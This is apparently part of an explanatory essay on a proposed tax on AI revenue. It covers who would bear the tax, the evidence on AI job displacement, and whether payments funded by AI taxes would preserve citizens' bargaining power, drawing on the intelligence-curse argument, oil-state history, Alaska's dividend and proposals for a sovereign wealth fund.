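The AI company would pay the tax, but its customers, investors or workers could end up bearing the cost. Customers would probably bear much of the cost of a uniform tax, because every rival would owe it too.

Businesses would pay first, at least for Anthropic's models. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on AI economics, cites an estimate that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who connect their own software to its models. Those customers could in turn pass the cost on by raising their own prices.

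Competition from models that businesses run themselves would make AI companies absorb more of the tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that a tax covering only access to outside models could encourage companies to develop AI internally. Large companies are better able to do that, so the tax might fall mainly on smaller ones.

Unprofitable AI companies would have to pay their share of the tax with investors' money. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss last quarter at $13.5 billion. A 3% tax on a quarter of its annualized revenue would be about $375 million and would increase that loss by about 3%. OpenAI could afford this for a while, since a source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

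If a few AI companies gained enough market power to earn unusually high profits, the government could tax those excess profits without discouraging useful production. A revenue tax targets them poorly because it also applies to sales that barely cover their costs. Wossnig simulates a country such as Britain that pays foreign companies for AI and finds that token and compute taxes capture little of the foreign owners' excess profits. A tax on AI revenue earned in the country captures more, as does a tax on licence fees sent abroad. Amodei's proposal taxes a share of revenue, so it is closer to these than a charge per token would be. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, including that the excess profits equal about an eighth of national output.

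The tax could also hurt workers who use AI. When AI makes an employee more productive, taxing the AI can reduce the wage the employer can afford to pay. A freelancer who buys her own subscription could pay the tax directly.

### Whether AI is displacing workers yet

The evidence so far does not show mass displacement. When Fortune covered Anthropic's proposals in June 2026, the latest US unemployment rate was 4.3%, well below the 10–20% Amodei had warned of a year earlier.

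A recent study by Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs links AI to more hiring. Headcount grew 10–12% more at businesses that use AI heavily than at similar businesses that were slower to adopt it, and the result also held for early-career workers, as Windfall Trust reports. But total employment could still fall if the heavy users take business from their rivals. If an accounting firm uses AI to win clients from a rival, for example, it might grow from 100 employees to 110 while the rival shrinks from 100 to 85, a net loss of five jobs. The Harvard researchers Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini also note that growing businesses may simply spend more on everything, including AI.

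Slow adoption may explain why larger effects haven't appeared yet. Researchers at MIT FutureTech found that AI adoption among S&P 500 companies rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025, with no detectable effect on productivity or capital spending. By Ramp's broader measure, 56.1% of businesses paid for AI in August 2026, up only 0.4 percentage points from the month before. Ramp economist Ara Kharazian told Nolan that, apart from coding agents, AI companies haven't built a product that meaningfully raises most white-collar workers' productivity.

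The unemployment rate may also be a poor early warning of job loss. Windfall Trust argues that hiring and labor force participation would show the effects sooner, because people who never get a first job or stop looking for one may not count as unemployed. Some of the entry-level losses Amodei predicted could therefore occur while the unemployment rate is low.

Amodei sounded more hopeful in May 2026. At a New York event, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. He linked this to the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI makes legal work cheaper, for example, people may buy so much more of it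 that lawyers stay in demand.

Whether workers keep their jobs as AI makes them more productive depends on how much demand grows. If ten lawyers each become ten times as productive, all ten will stay employed only if clients want ten times as much legal work. If demand only triples, three lawyers can do all the work. Amodei said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption", so new demand might arrive too late for many of the people who lose their jobs.

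Goldman Sachs forecasts an outcome between these extremes, with AI temporarily displacing just over 9% of US workers, or roughly 15 million people, during a ten-year transition. If they lost their jobs at an even pace and each spent six months out of work, about 750,000 would need support at any one time. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $9 billion a year, which a 3% tax would cover once taxed AI revenue reached $300 billion.

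## Whether payments give citizens back their bargaining power

A tax could replace every lost wage and still leave people with less influence than they had as workers, because they would have no work to withhold. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine explain why this matters in The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays published in April 2025, a month before Amodei suggested his tax. The essays don't discuss the tax, but their argument applies to any plan that replaces wages with payments from the state.

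### The intelligence curse

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that states and companies treat people well because people bring in money or can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or revolting. States benefit from schools, roads and fair courts because these make citizens more productive, and productive citizens pay more tax. Technology companies offer high salaries and free meals because skilled employees could leave for a competitor.

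If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, these investments would stop paying off. A state could tax AI companies instead of workers, and companies could replace employees with AI. Drago and Laine don't think a preference for human services would solve the problem. Most parents may want a human teacher, but someone has to fund the school, and the state would no longer earn anything back from educating children.

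Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Many of these countries are rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource and little from taxing their people's work. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse because oil runs out and a state needs some people to extract it, whereas AI keeps improving and could also replace soldiers and officials.

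*What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* (Drago and Laine, 2025), published two days after the Axios interview, cites Amodei's job forecast but not his tax. It calls work "most people's primary bargaining chip" and warns against relying on a universal basic income that might never arrive. Such a payment replaces a worker's income without giving the state or an employer a new reason to need her.

Drago and Laine also doubt that governments would adopt a generous basic income or keep it. The Intelligence Curse cites *The Great Leveler*, a history which found that large reductions in inequality came from war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice. A country that spent its AI revenue on citizens could also fall behind one that spent it on more AI. The best default outcome Drago and Laine foresee is a richer, more unequal version of Norway,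 where everyone lives well but people without capital have almost no chance of changing anything.

The argument depends on AI replacing nearly all paid work. If it displaced a tenth of workers, the other nine-tenths would still pay taxes and could still strike, and they could use that leverage to defend payments to the rest. The argument also depends on incentives outweighing habits and institutions. The Intelligence Curse concedes that cultures and governments are slow to change, but argues that incentives shape societies in the long run. When armies relied on scarce bronze, for example, a small warrior elite held power. Iron let states arm much of the population, and power spread more widely.

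### A state that lives on AI taxes

Amodei's 3% tax would not make the United States a rentier state, because at current sales it would raise $4 billion a year from OpenAI and Anthropic, less than a thousandth of federal revenue. But a tax large enough to fund a basic income could also free the government from needing workers' taxes. Rejecting the tax wouldn't prevent this, because if wage taxes disappeared, the government would have to tax AI profits in some other way or manage with less revenue.

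Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. They put oil's share of state revenue at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022.

A government funded by AI taxes could also come to depend on the AI companies. If three companies paid half of its revenue, suspending an unsafe model would reduce the money available for pensions and schools, and the companies could threaten to stop investing if the government raised their taxes. Taxing sales where the customer lives would weaken a threat to relocate, but not a threat to withdraw a service. The government would have leverage too, and might be tempted to nationalize the AI companies, as many oil-producing countries did with their oil industries in the 1970s. Ordinary citizens would not necessarily benefit from either the companies'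 leverage or nationalization.

A related theory, gradual disempowerment, holds that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power, because institutions would respond less to people as they came to need people less. Irwin and colleagues accept this theory and warn that states will lose their incentive to look after citizens once most state revenue comes from taxing AI. Their own token tax also taxes AI, but only its final use, so the state would at least have a reason to want consumers to have money to spend. This incentive is weak if the state supplies the money. At a 3% rate, someone who receives $1,000 from the state and spends $50 of it on AI returns $1.50 in tax.

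*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that even if wages disappear, AI's earnings will go to the owners of capital, who will be people. If AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, people could tax them at more than 50%. This is a good reason to doubt that humanity as a whole would lose control, as long as AI systems do what their owners want. But the paper accepts that power could end up with relatively few capital owners, executives and officials. Most people would then be in roughly the position that Drago and Laine fear.

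### What oil states show

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource incomes of a little over $8,000 per person a year, and a single autocrat ruled each country throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Neither ruler depended on taxing his people's work, so something else must explain the difference. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to survive.

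People can therefore win public services without being economically useful. Drago and Laine answer that rulers can withdraw the services once the threat passes, and that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. They may be right, but that is a prediction about AI that we can't confirm from the history of oil states.

Political scientists also disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. Weak institutions may keep a country from developing other industries and from becoming democratic, in which case oil causes neither problem. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to rule out such explanations by comparing each country with itself over time, and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and weaker democracy. Their 2011 version used data going back to 1800.

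In *The big oil change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reexamined the data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries gaining control of their oil income in the 1970s. Lall reached the same conclusion after estimating the missing data in Haber and Menaldo's analysis.

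Countries running out of oil provide another test. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and found that 33 of them were more democratic ten years later. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among larger producers.

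The later studies provide good evidence that the curse is real and that it depends on governments controlling the money. A large AI tax would give governments similar control. But the research is mostly about whether oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic, so it is less informative about countries that are already democratic. *Oil discoveries and democracy* calls the evidence on those countries ambiguous, with some studies finding that oil makes democracies more stable and others finding no benefit.

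Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy for decades before it found oil. The Intelligence Curse values Norway's state-owned investment fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway shows that strong institutions can share resource income widely, but not that those institutions would survive without workers' leverage. Norwegians still have that leverage because, according to The Intelligence Curse's figure, about 70% of state revenue comes from sources other than oil.

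Alaska is closer to a state that pays people without needing their taxes. It has no personal income tax, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund financed by oil revenue. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting each resident's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature has to approve the money each year and that the governor can veto it, even though a state law sets a formula for the payment.

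Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising a full dividend, but the 2019 payment was only $1,606. It reached $3,284 in 2022 and fell to $1,000 by 2025, according to the findings in Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Alaskans' votes have preserved the dividend but have not guaranteed its size. When a veto halved the dividend in 2016, most Alaskans had wages to fall back on, but a household living entirely on such a payment would have lost half its income.

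### Why payments might last anyway

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that essentially every developed country makes large payments to people whose labor the economy doesn't value highly, including many elderly and disabled people. They see nothing that would inherently prevent such payments from continuing indefinitely. Citizens would still have votes, courts and political organizations, and if most people lived on the payments, a politician who cut them would anger most voters.

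But today's recipients have allies with economic leverage. Workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to collect them, and many have parents who already do. If almost nobody worked, recipients would have to rely on their votes and on officials obeying election results. The reply therefore holds only if democracy can outlast the economic conditions in which it grew. Amodei has doubts about that, and told Axios that democracy's balance of power depends on people having economic leverage.

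Payments could also increase workers' bargaining power as long as employers can't replace them with AI. A warehouse worker with a secure $1,000 a month can turn down a dangerous shift or stay on strike longer, and her employer may have to offer better terms. The payment has to be large enough to live on for a while, and $33 a month is far too little. When she bargains with the state, the payment gives her time to campaign and organize, but no new way to penalize the government for refusing her demands.

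In *Beyond Redistribution*, Ava Liu, a researcher at Harvard Law School, says she thinks payments could even weaken workers. She accepts that a basic income could reduce inequality and help people who lose their jobs. But she argues that companies might automate more aggressively if they knew the state would support the people they replaced, while executives kept control over how they used the technology. She wants to strengthen unions and give workers more say in decisions about automation. Unions can bargain over which jobs a company automates, but only while the company still needs the people they represent.

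The timing of the tax may matter as much as its size. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass it while they still have reasons to care about citizens. Workers could use the leverage they have now to win a law that protects them later. Norway's history supports acting early, since its institutions came before the oil money. Recipients would also grow used to the payments and defend them.

Irwin and colleagues don't explain why a government that no longer needed workers would keep the law. The tax could also be law for years without paying anyone, because they suggest a delayed phase-in, and few people would fight to save a benefit they had never received. A small tax that started now and paid a visible dividend would probably be harder to repeal, though a later government could still shrink the dividend, as Alaska's did.

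### Payments, ownership and jobs

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing AI's gains by how much control citizens get over capital, the machines and companies that produce the income. A basic income gives them very little control. They can vote for politicians who tax and regulate AI companies, but they own no part of those companies. A legislature can end the payments just by repealing the tax or spending the money on something else.

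A sovereign wealth fund gives the state shares, so it can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Sanders's bill combines this with a tax. Companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, including data centers and advanced robotics, would issue new shares until the Treasury held 50% of their equity. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) also see a tax as the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI.

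A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose the public's representatives on company boards. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Their goals would include worker welfare and public safety, even when these conflicted with profits. This arrangement would give the public more influence over AI companies than a 3% tax would, as long as the public could still influence the commission.

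The payments themselves would be less secure. The bill authorizes spending 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus costs, but Congress would have to approve the money and could choose to spend it on health care, education or housing. Alaskans' dividend has the same weakness. The bill also bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come mostly from dividends, and fast-growing companies often pay none. If the fund held $1 trillion and Congress paid out the full 5%, each American would receive about $150 a year. A fund as large per person as Norway's could pay each person $15,000 a year.

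Giving people their own shares, which Trammell and Ho call universal basic capital, would make the income harder to take away. Each citizen would receive dividends and vote at shareholder meetings without going through the state. A government that wanted the money back would have to tax millions of owners or seize their property. The investment accounts in Anthropic's framework are a modest step in this direction. But people might sell their shares when they needed cash, unless the law stopped them, and they would still depend on the state to enforce their property rights.

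Small shareholders would also have little leverage individually, because a company loses almost nothing when one of them objects. Trammell and Ho therefore consider an extreme version in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment and can shut it down or even destroy it. This comes closest to a strike, since owners could stop production by withholding something the economy needs. It would also let angry, careless or hacked owners disable critical infrastructure. Trammell and Ho acknowledge these dangers and use the idea mainly to show how far citizens' control could extend.

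Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful for as long as possible. The Intelligence Curse proposes technical defenses against AI disasters, so that governments have less reason to centralize control of AI. It also calls for spreading AI's capabilities widely and strengthening democratic institutions. People would use AI tools that made their work more valuable, run models on affordable hardware and keep control of their data. Later, each person might have an AI agent that knew their judgment and tastes and earned money for them.

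The state would tax the person's income instead of the agent's activity, which is nearly the reverse of a token tax. A government that depended on millions of people's earnings would still have a reason to help them prosper. A token tax would probably miss models that people run themselves, and so would encourage the independence that Drago and Laine want.

Drago and Laine admit that tools for human workers are not a permanent solution. In April 2025 they expected people to keep some advantages over AI for at least a few years, and AI has improved faster since then. If the agent can eventually work without its owner's help, her income comes from owning it, much like a dividend. She would then need it to stay competitive with the largest companies' agents. Drago and Laine also support constitutional guarantees of basic needs and a wealth fund that pays citizens directly, but they don't expect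 institutional solutions to be stable on their own. A constitutional guarantee would at least be harder to cut than Alaska's dividend, because a legislature couldn't change it in an ordinary budget.

Jobs created by the government, such as those in Casar's bill, could restore more leverage than a payment would. Child-care workers can form a union, and a strike affects parents the same day. They have leverage if the public needs the service and AI can't provide it. If AI could do the work just as well, the workers would be relying on the bill's requirement that a human perform the main duties, and a strike might persuade Congress to drop it.
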